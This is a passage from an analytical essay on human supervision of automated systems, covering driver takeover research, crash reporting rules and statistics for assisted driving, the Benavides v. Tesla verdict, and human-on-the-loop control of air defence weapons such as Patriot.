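*“Take over!”* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested drivers in a simulator who had either five or seven seconds to take over from an automated car. Drivers given five seconds acted sooner but generally made worse decisions. This supports warning people as early as possible, and after the Asiana 214 crash, the NTSB asked for low-speed alerts that take the phase of flight into account. But earlier warnings would not have helped in the Tesla crashes where, NHTSA alleges, the car had not detected the problem.

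The case for simpler modes is strong, though it rests more on accidents than on experiments, partly because it is hard to remove one mode from an aircraft without changing anything else. If the 777's automatic thrust had guarded against low speed in every mode, the pilot flying's mistaken belief about it would have been close enough to correct. Removing an exception like this seems more reliable than teaching it to every pilot.

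*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in which 59 Swedish drivers used a simulated automated car in snow. Drivers who could see a continuous indication of how well the automation was performing took over faster when necessary. They also spent more time looking away from the road, apparently because they relied on the indicator to know when to look up. Looking away more may be acceptable at Level 3, but a Level 2 driver has to catch the failures that the indicator misses.

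McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found a similar benefit for pilots. They gave 30 flying instructors a simulated aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Those who could see the aid's confidence as it changed stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. In both experiments the display gave useful information about the system's limits. But a car whose software has failed to recognise glare could show high confidence until it crashed, which would be worse than showing nothing.

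Telling people about the system's limits is not enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour before it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had been told explicitly about the system's limitations. Even so, 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the object. They saw it but expected the car to avoid it.

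A more promising way to detect degradation is to add a second sensor that fails under different conditions. More sensors of the same kind may not help, since ice affected all three of Air France 447's probes at nearly the same time, and low sun can dazzle several forward-facing cameras at once. Radar is unaffected by glare and works fairly well in fog. But it has other weaknesses, including false detections that can make a car brake for no reason, so the software needs a way to decide which sensor to rely on. Even when it can't decide, it can use the disagreement as a reason to warn the driver.

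## What happens after a failure: reporting, crash statistics and liability

When a supervisor misses a fault and an accident follows, investigators can help prevent the next one by finding out what the machine and the person each did. Aviation authorities have long done this. Road authorities only recently began to collect comparable information about driver assistance, and no one can yet tell from it whether supervised driving is safer than ordinary driving.

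### How aviation learns from accidents and near misses

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where an airliner crashes must investigate. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative. The investigators' only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts decide separately who is to blame. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies and crews less reason to withhold information.

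Investigators also have good evidence from an airliner's two recorders. One keeps at least the last 25 hours of flight data, including the autopilot's modes, and the other records sound in the cockpit. Searchers took almost two years to find the recorders of Air France 447, nearly 4,000 metres down in the Atlantic. Until then, investigators had automatic maintenance messages that pointed to inconsistent speed readings, but nothing to show that the pilot flying had kept pulling the nose up.

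Accidents are too rare to reveal every weakness, so aviation authorities also collect reports of mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

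In 1976 the United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System to fill this gap. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. The FAA, which can punish pilots, pays for the system but doesn't learn who reported what. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

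Such reports can't show how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. They also depend on what people choose to write down. The Lion Air captain who recovered from the MCAS fault the night before the crash noted some of the symptoms in the aircraft's log. He didn't mention that the control column had shaken or that he had switched off the stabiliser motor, so the next crew took over without the most useful information.

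### What investigators have after a car crash

A car's crash recorder typically keeps only about five seconds of speed, braking and similar data from before the impact. Police usually investigate crashes, mainly to establish whether a driver broke the law. The NTSB investigates only a small number of road crashes. In June 2026 it began investigating one in Texas in which a Tesla Model 3, reportedly in self-driving mode, hit a house and killed a woman.

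ETSC argues that authorities should treat crashes with assisted driving more like aviation accidents, because a software failure affects every car that runs the same software. This is a good argument because, unlike a drunk driver's mistake, a system's failure to detect a stationary vehicle will probably recur in thousands of other cars. In Europe it is still unclear who would investigate. In July a Swiss representative asked who would analyse safety data from the countries that had recognised the Dutch approval of Tesla's system. RDW answered that it would discuss any incident with the authorities in the country where it happened.

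### The US Standing General Order

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of these results:

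- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user.

The company must report the crash within five calendar days of hearing about it. A news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified the account. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

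Under the 2025 version, a company no longer has to report a Level 2 car's crash if the car needs towing but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. It must still report such a crash if the car was driving itself under an ADS. Counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not directly comparable. NHTSA also removed a one-day deadline and most duplicate reports.

In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order and then left it unchanged, for reasons given in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). One commenter wanted to exempt Level 2 systems. NHTSA refused because crash reports on these systems had led to numerous investigations. It expects about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year from some 43 manufacturers. It also refused to require reports of near misses or of the distance that cars drive with the system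 on, and described the order as an early-warning mechanism not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

NHTSA can find a defect without mileage figures, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports without them. Without reports of near misses, NHTSA also loses the kind of warning that the United crew could have given in 1974.

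Crash counts are hard to compare between companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. If two companies' cars each have 100 reportable crashes, but one company learns of 95 and the other of 30, the first company's cars will look about three times as dangerous because it has better data.

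Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complain that Tesla is the only company that regularly does this. The written account is the item most likely to show what the driver and the system were doing, so withholding it makes the public data much less useful.

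### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UNECE asks for less detail about each crash but more about ordinary use:

| | US order, Level 2 | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, hospital treatment, airbag, or vulnerable road user hit | Injury needing medical assistance; airbag or similar device deployed |
| System on within | 30 seconds before the crash | 5 seconds before the crash |
| First report | Within five days | "As soon as practical" |
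| Distance driven | Not required | At least yearly |
| Publication | Monthly, with redactions | Not required by the reporting rules |

A system on standby still counts as on, so the five-second window excludes less than it seems to. After the first report, the manufacturer must investigate whether the system played a part and tell the approval authority what action it will take. If the design needs fixing, the authority must inform its counterparts in other countries.

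The yearly report must include how often cars stopped because the driver didn't respond, and how often the system switched itself off because of a failure or because it had crossed its boundaries. These figures provide some information about supervision even when nobody crashes. The report doesn't have to include how often drivers corrected the system, which would be the most direct measure of how much it needs a supervisor. Manufacturers also investigate their own crashes, so the authority depends heavily on the company it is checking.

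### Does supervised driving reduce crashes?

Most cars with Level 2 assistance also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), and many have lane departure prevention. These features intervene only when a crash or an unintended lane departure is close, whereas Level 2 assistance works continuously. A simple comparison of cars with and without Level 2 assistance therefore credits it for crashes that the emergency features prevented.

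The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, used insurance claims to try to separate the effect of Level 2 systems from that of AEB and collision warning. IIHS (2024) summarises the results. Nissan Rogues with AEB and collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and BMWs with these features had 13% fewer. Adding the Level 2 system brought no further significant reduction for either make. But the claims data don't include the type of road, so the many claims for minor bumps in town could hide a benefit on motorways.

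Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for that hidden benefit. The study used police-reported crashes of the same vehicles in 17 US states and counted only the types that Level 2 assistance might prevent, on motorways and similar roads. It adjusted for distance driven, state, model year and the driver's age and sex. For Rogues that ran into the back of another vehicle, the results were:

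| Equipment | Crash rate compared with no such system |
|---|---|
| AEB | 49% lower |
| AEB and adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| AEB and Level 2 | 62% lower |

Compared with AEB alone, Level 2 was associated with a further 26% reduction, at the edge of statistical significance. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference, because the reduction was larger (43%) on roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers rarely have the system on.

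Better headlights are one possible explanation, since IIHS found that Rogues with Level 2 had them more often. These Rogues were also less likely to leave their lane by accident, and the difference was largest in the dark. For BMWs, Level 2 was associated with 11% fewer lane departures than lane departure prevention alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Cicchino concludes that Level 2 should be considered a convenience feature until strong evidence shows otherwise, and the NTSB took a similar view in March 2026. This is a reasonable default, but the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It didn't record whether a system was on, and owners vary greatly in how much they use one. If a system cut lane-departure crashes by 30% when on, and drivers used it for 20% of their motorway distance, the overall reduction would be 6%. The study had 69 such crashes among Rogues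 with Level 2, and chance typically shifts a count that size by about 12%. The cars were also early designs, from 2013 to 2019.

Even a very good system could prevent only a small share of all crashes if it works only on motorways. Cicchino notes that only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstates. If drivers used the system for half their interstate driving, it could address about 3% of all crashes, and automatic emergency braking already prevents some of those. A system that also works in towns could address many more, but it would face harder conditions.

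HLDI's latest study, of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, adds to the evidence for emergency features. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that the benefits increased as Mazda combined and updated these features. Some bundles cut claims by as much as 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026).

### Tesla's mileage figures

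Tesla's published figures suggest a much larger benefit for FSD, which also drives in towns. Internet Info Agency (2026) gives the company's February 2026 figures for the average distance between major collisions:

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| US average | 660,000 |
| Tesla, manual, without active safety features | 860,000 |
| Tesla, manual, with active safety features | 2.18 million |
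| Tesla with FSD | 5.3 million |

Moving down the table one row at a time, the distance grows by factors of about 1.3, 2.5 and 2.4, which multiply to the factor of eight between the US average and FSD. The first factor reflects differences between Teslas and the average car. The second reflects emergency features such as AEB, along with any differences between drivers who use them and those who don't. Only the third could be due to FSD.

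Markey and Blumenthal list several flaws in Tesla's method. Two affect only the comparison with the US average. Tesla counted its own crashes by airbag deployment but used national figures for crashes that required a tow, and the average American car is much older than the average Tesla. Another flaw affects the count of FSD crashes, because Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it. Wang and Zhou's recordings showed that a conflict can last longer than that after a takeover, so this window could miss some crashes that FSD helped to cause.

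Misclassifying FSD collisions as manual probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the collision rates for FSD and for manual driving with active safety features. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles with FSD. Tesla would have to have classified more than 1,000 FSD collisions as manual to bring the FSD rate up to the manual one. The choice of roads is a more likely explanation for much of the gap.

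### How the road can make a useless system look safe

In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the distance that Americans drove but had only 10% of the crashes. Per mile, other roads therefore had about three times as many crashes:

*(90% ÷ 74%) ÷ (10% ÷ 26%) ≈ 3.2*

Suppose that the overall average is two crashes per million miles. This works out at about 0.77 on interstates and 2.43 elsewhere. Now suppose that a driver-assistance system has no effect on safety at all, but that drivers use it mostly on interstates:

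| | Share of miles on interstates | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 0.94 | 1.07 million |
| System off | 15% | 2.18 | 0.46 million |

The useless system appears to cut crashes by 57%. Even if it raised the crash rate on each type of road by 50%, cars would still crash 36% less often per mile with it on than with it off. According to Cicchino, when the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's older Autopilot figures for the amount of motorway driving, the gap in crash rates between driving with and without Autopilot shrank.

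Tesla's more recent evidence partly answers this objection. *Article 39*, a web page supporting Tesla's request for European approval, compares FSD on each class of road with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, based on nearly two billion miles in 2025. This is the best evidence so far that supervised driving can reduce crashes, and road class alone doesn't explain the reduction.

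But drivers may still turn FSD off in heavy rain, at a confusing junction or when they want to drive fast. The people who use FSD most may also be more careful than other drivers. Each of these would make FSD look safer than it is. EVwire reports that Tesla also has data from about 70,000 users in five European countries. That data will help show whether the American results apply in Europe, but it can't remove these biases.

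A randomised rollout could remove most of them. Tesla could offer the system first to randomly chosen owners, then compare all the crashes in that group with all the crashes among owners still waiting, whatever roads they drove on and whether or not the system was on. An independent body would need access to the data.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Crash statistics can't show who should pay for a particular crash. The most important American verdict so far concerns Tesla's Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend,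 Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed a third. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists Tesla's share as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, as Fortune (2025) reported.

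Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people. The jury concluded that the way Tesla had designed and introduced the system had helped make drivers inattentive.

The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, and that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer. Airline accident investigators do not normally depend on the manufacturer or a hacker for the basic record of a crash.

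Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, calling the result contrary to Florida law and "common sense", according to Electrek (2026). Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. The case is now before the regional federal appeals court. In July, a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the appeals court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

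That concern is weaker because General Motors was already selling a system with better safeguards in 2019. Its Super Cruise used a camera to watch the driver and worked only on mapped motorways. NHTSA later judged Autopilot's safeguards unusually weak for the industry. The punitive damages are easier to question because they are almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

### China's answer

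Courts elsewhere have put more emphasis on the driver. In February 2026 the newspaper *National Business Daily* reported that China's Supreme People's Court had made clear for the first time that drivers remain responsible for safety after they switch on driver assistance. The court held criminally responsible a drunk man who had turned the system on and gone to sleep in the front passenger seat. The question matters a great deal in China, where more than 69% of new passenger cars had Level 2 assistance in early 2026, according to *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026), an article in the same newspaper.

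That result seems right, but criminal responsibility for a driver who leaves the driver's seat doesn't settle whether a manufacturer should also pay when a sober driver makes a predictable mistake. The Miami jury made the manufacturer pay even though it blamed the driver more.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

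One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that a valve had received the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another example is Air France 447, where public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation, which had suddenly handed them control of a confusing aircraft. Elish argues that the blame is out of proportion to the operator's control, which can be true even when the operator is partly at fault.

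The usual reply is that clear responsibility deters misuse. Drivers who know they will be held responsible for a crash have a reason to stay sober, put the phone away and keep watching the road. Some would take more risks if they expected the manufacturer to be blamed instead. The driver is also the only person in the car who can prevent a crash when one is imminent.

This reply works for deliberate choices, such as drinking or going to sleep, but much less well for attention that fades involuntarily. Urging Mackworth's observers to concentrate did not help, and the threat of a penalty may not do much better. Deterrence also applies to companies. If the driver always takes all the blame, a manufacturer has less reason to spend money on a better camera or to limit where the system works.

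The prosecution after the Tempe crash fits Elish's argument best, because only the operator, Vasquez, was convicted, even though Uber also had safety failings. But an attentive operator would have had time to respond, so Vasquez had real control and gave it up by looking down. Her punishment is less of a problem than the fact that Uber faced no charge for decisions that made her lapse more likely and more dangerous.

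In *Benavides*, by contrast, most of the money came from the manufacturer. That outcome took more than six years and a trial, which Tesla could have avoided by settling. ETSC reports that Tesla has settled other cases, including one brought by the daughter of a woman who died in 2023 after a Tesla using FSD hit her. A settlement compensates the family, but the public may never see the evidence about what the system did.

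The human operator is easiest to blame for a failure when outsiders cannot see the data. After the 737 MAX crashes, some early commentators blamed the pilots, but flight recorders and independent investigations then exposed the flaws in MCAS and in Boeing's assumptions. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

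A fair test for blaming a supervisor is whether an attentive person in the same seat would have had the time and information to prevent the harm. By that test, McGee and the drunk man in China are both clearly to blame. A driver whose car stops at a red light and then suddenly pulls out into crossing traffic may not be, even though UN Regulation 171 would still hold the driver responsible for controlling the car.

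## Human-on-the-loop supervision of weapons

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that fire by themselves unless a human on the loop stops them, mainly against missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

### Where the phrase came from

The US Air Force's 2009 long-range plan for unmanned aircraft predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, brought the phrase into the public debate and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous if nobody supervised it or if the supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop.

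Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which uses different terms. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the two vocabularies roughly as follows:

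| Loop term | Pentagon category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Operator | Most armed drones |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Weapon, but an operator can override it | Phalanx, a ship's anti-missile gun |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | Weapon | Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts for radars |

The Pentagon thus treats a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon. A weapon can also change category while its hardware stays the same. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

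### What the US directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires operator-supervised weapons to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has malfunctioned. The directive doesn't define "unacceptable" or set a minimum time for the operator to respond. Its wording also allows for some damage before the engagement ends.

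Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend an occupied base, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against attacks that are very urgent or come in overwhelming numbers. The 2023 version added a separate exemption for weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, however urgent or large the attack is.

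Both exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, whereas the 2012 version ruled out selecting humans as targets. Neither wording protects the crew of a misidentified aircraft, because an aircraft is equipment even with people inside. Officials could still approve operator-supervised weapons outside the exemptions, including one designed for attack.

Weapons in every category must be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to Just Security, this standard has no agreed definition, and in 2016 the US mission to the UN described it as deliberately vague because the right level varies with the situation. A commander who decides where and when to switch on an anti-missile gun might meet the standard even if no one judges individual shots.

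Other requirements are more concrete. The controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's state, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must include realistic enemy countermeasures. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input.

The directive's current text may soon be replaced. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version as of early December, though the deadline was 3 September. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January had apparently already dropped the human-judgment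 requirement, although the published directive still contains it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules.

A week after the White House order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire. An enemy might even cause such an incident deliberately, by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's soldiers or civilians so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Concerns about supervision usually focus on operators missing accidental machine errors, but in this kind of attack the operator would have to spot an error designed to look convincing.

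### How a supervised air defence system works

In 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, named Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns as autonomous systems that the US military had used for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Aegis links a ship's radar to its missiles. On land, the US Army's best-known equivalent is Patriot, which fires missiles from truck-mounted launchers.

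These systems go through much the same steps. Radar detects an object and follows it, creating a "track". Software classifies the track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, based on its speed, height and path. The system may also send a coded radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It then ranks the threats by what they are likely to hit and how soon. In a semi-automatic mode, the operator must approve the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless the operator stops it.

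The operator sees symbols on a screen and usually cannot see the object. If the software has labelled an airliner as a missile, the operator has to detect the error from secondary details such as its height or its position in an air corridor. The crew make many of the most important decisions earlier, when they choose the mode, load the IFF codes and set which kinds of track the system may engage.

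### How long an operator has to stop a shot

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. The standard approximation for the distance at which radar can first detect it is

*distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)*

with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, this gives about 27.6 km. The French Exocet flies at about 315 metres per second according to published figures, so it would cover that distance in 88 seconds. A missile at twice the speed of sound, or about 680 metres per second, would take 41 seconds.

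The operator gets only part of that time. Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to confirm and classify the track and must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. An interceptor averaging 800 metres per second takes just over 6 seconds to cover that distance, so it has to launch while the missile is still 7 to 9 km away.

Guns have much shorter ranges. According to published descriptions, the Dutch Goalkeeper gun destroys a missile flying at twice the speed of sound 5.5 seconds after detecting it. The gun fires while the missile is between 1,500 and 300 metres away. The missile covers those 1,200 metres in 1.8 seconds, which leaves 3.7 seconds between detection and the first shot.

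| Incoming missile and defence | Detection to impact | Time to stop the first shot |
|---|---|---|
| Exocet, interceptor missile | 88 s | About 56 s |
| Twice the speed of sound, interceptor missile | 41 s | About 17 s |
| Twice the speed of sound, Goalkeeper gun | About 6 s | Less than 4 s |

These figures are optimistic for the interceptor, because waves can hide a low missile from radar until it is well inside the horizon. If eight fast missiles arrived together, an operator with 17 seconds would have about two seconds for each. An operator might be able to check a doubtful track in 56 seconds, but in less than four seconds can do little more than react to the label on the screen. For a gun like Goalkeeper, the meaningful decision is whether to put it in automatic mode.

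### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected it, and the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no answer and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

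The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in summary in 2004, found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad and that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed without the crew knowing. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes. It also lacked some of its communications equipment, which cut it off from the wider air picture.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

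On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. The US military concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared, a headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The precaution failed because those giving the order did not realise that it would also release the missiles, a form of mode confusion.

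In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the performance of the Patriot missile system. It credited Patriot with success against all nine ballistic missiles it had engaged, but found that its identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed poorly and that Patriot units lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

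The number of friendly flights helps explain the board's concern. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign. If all of them had passed within range of a Patriot, and the software had misclassified one in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Even though the software was 99.99% accurate on friendly flights, nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would have been friendly aircraft, and a crew that trusted every label would have fired at them.

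Only the second of these cases clearly counts against on-the-loop control, though critics often cite them for that purpose. The Tornado's crew died after operators who had a minute to decide chose to fire. The case suggests that requiring human approval can fail too, at least when the person approving has little information beyond the machine's classification.

### From active control to passive supervision

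*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that the shootdowns were part of a wider pattern. Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. As designers automated more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They had little to do most of the time, but then had only seconds to judge whether a complicated system was right. The complacency experiments on reliable automation suggest that this change is dangerous.

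Bode and Watts call operators' control of air defence systems "meaningless" in two senses. During an attack, the system's speed and complexity prevent the operator from deliberating, and over the decades, each new automated function has left operators with less to control. The armed forces of at least 89 countries use air defence systems, and Bode and Watts worry that this everyday practice is setting the standard for how much human control is acceptable, without any government having to defend that standard openly.

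Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control at the moment of attack. Operators must understand how the system makes decisions, including its known weaknesses. They must also know enough about the situation around them and be able to question the system's choice of target instead of trusting it. The Tornado's attackers arguably fell short on all three. Bode and Watts add that rigorous training is necessary but "not a panacea".

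The study is better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails. Its four systems were chosen because they had been involved in disasters, and cases where an operator correctly stops a false engagement rarely make the news.

One of the four cases also complicates the argument. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing 290 people. The cruiser's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain decided to fire. The crew had active control and misread accurate data under stress. More human involvement would not have helped unless they had also had a clearer display or more time.

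### Is the power to stop an attack enough?

Supporters of on-the-loop weapons argue that a human who can intervene is better than none, and that a ship under missile attack has no time for stricter human control. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate *Stark* with two Exocets and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. The case shows that people can die while a weapon waits for a human decision. It was also a failure of supervision, because the crew did not recognise the danger in time to switch the gun to automatic.

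The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, rejects this kind of control. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, and ranks control in five levels:

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting an attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a computer suggests | Could be acceptable, with enough time to deliberate |
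| 3 | Approves a target that the computer has chosen | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a short time to veto the computer's attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Has no part in selecting or attacking the target | Unacceptable |

Level 4 is on-the-loop control with a short time limit. Sharkey's first objection is that people under time pressure use fast, automatic reasoning, which tends to accept a suggestion, ignore missing evidence and invent a story that fits. This encourages automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. A short veto window would therefore "leave no room for doubt or deliberation".

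The second objection is legal. The laws of war require attackers to check their targets and, when in doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian. When human supervisors have only a veto, the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, so doubt or hesitation favours firing.

Sharkey's best experimental evidence concerns level 3. In a study by the engineer Missy Cummings, people supervised simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight, and those who only approved the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong. It seems reasonable to expect similar or worse results from people with only a few seconds to object, but the study didn't test that. Sharkey also cites the Patriot shootdowns, which he misdates to 2004, as errors caused by having too little time to veto. That explanation fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one.

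The legal objection is strongest where civilians could resemble the target. Hardly anything except a missile crosses the sea at 680 metres per second a few metres above the waves, so presuming that such an object is hostile puts few civilians at risk. An automatic weapon that attacked vehicles in a town could endanger many more. Sharkey has elsewhere classed automatic defences against incoming munitions separately from autonomous weapons, which is more sensible than applying the five levels to them literally.

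Boulanin and colleagues, writing for a Swedish peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, would rely less on the operator's reactions and more on restrictions set in advance. They recommended combining human supervision with limits on a weapon's targets, its time and area of operation, and its operating environment. In *Out of the Loop*, a legal reply to *Losing Humanity*, Schmitt and Thurnher argue that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. In their view, legality depends on whether a weapon can distinguish lawful targets and on how commanders use it, and the law doesn't require a person to watch each attack.

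Restrictions like these can work even when a supervisor has no time to intervene. For example, software that allowed a ship's gun to fire only at objects below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second would spare nearly all civil aircraft, even if the operator was asleep. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might also have saved the Tornado. Testing and certification can check such limits before anyone uses the weapon, but they can't ensure that an operator will be alert on a particular night.

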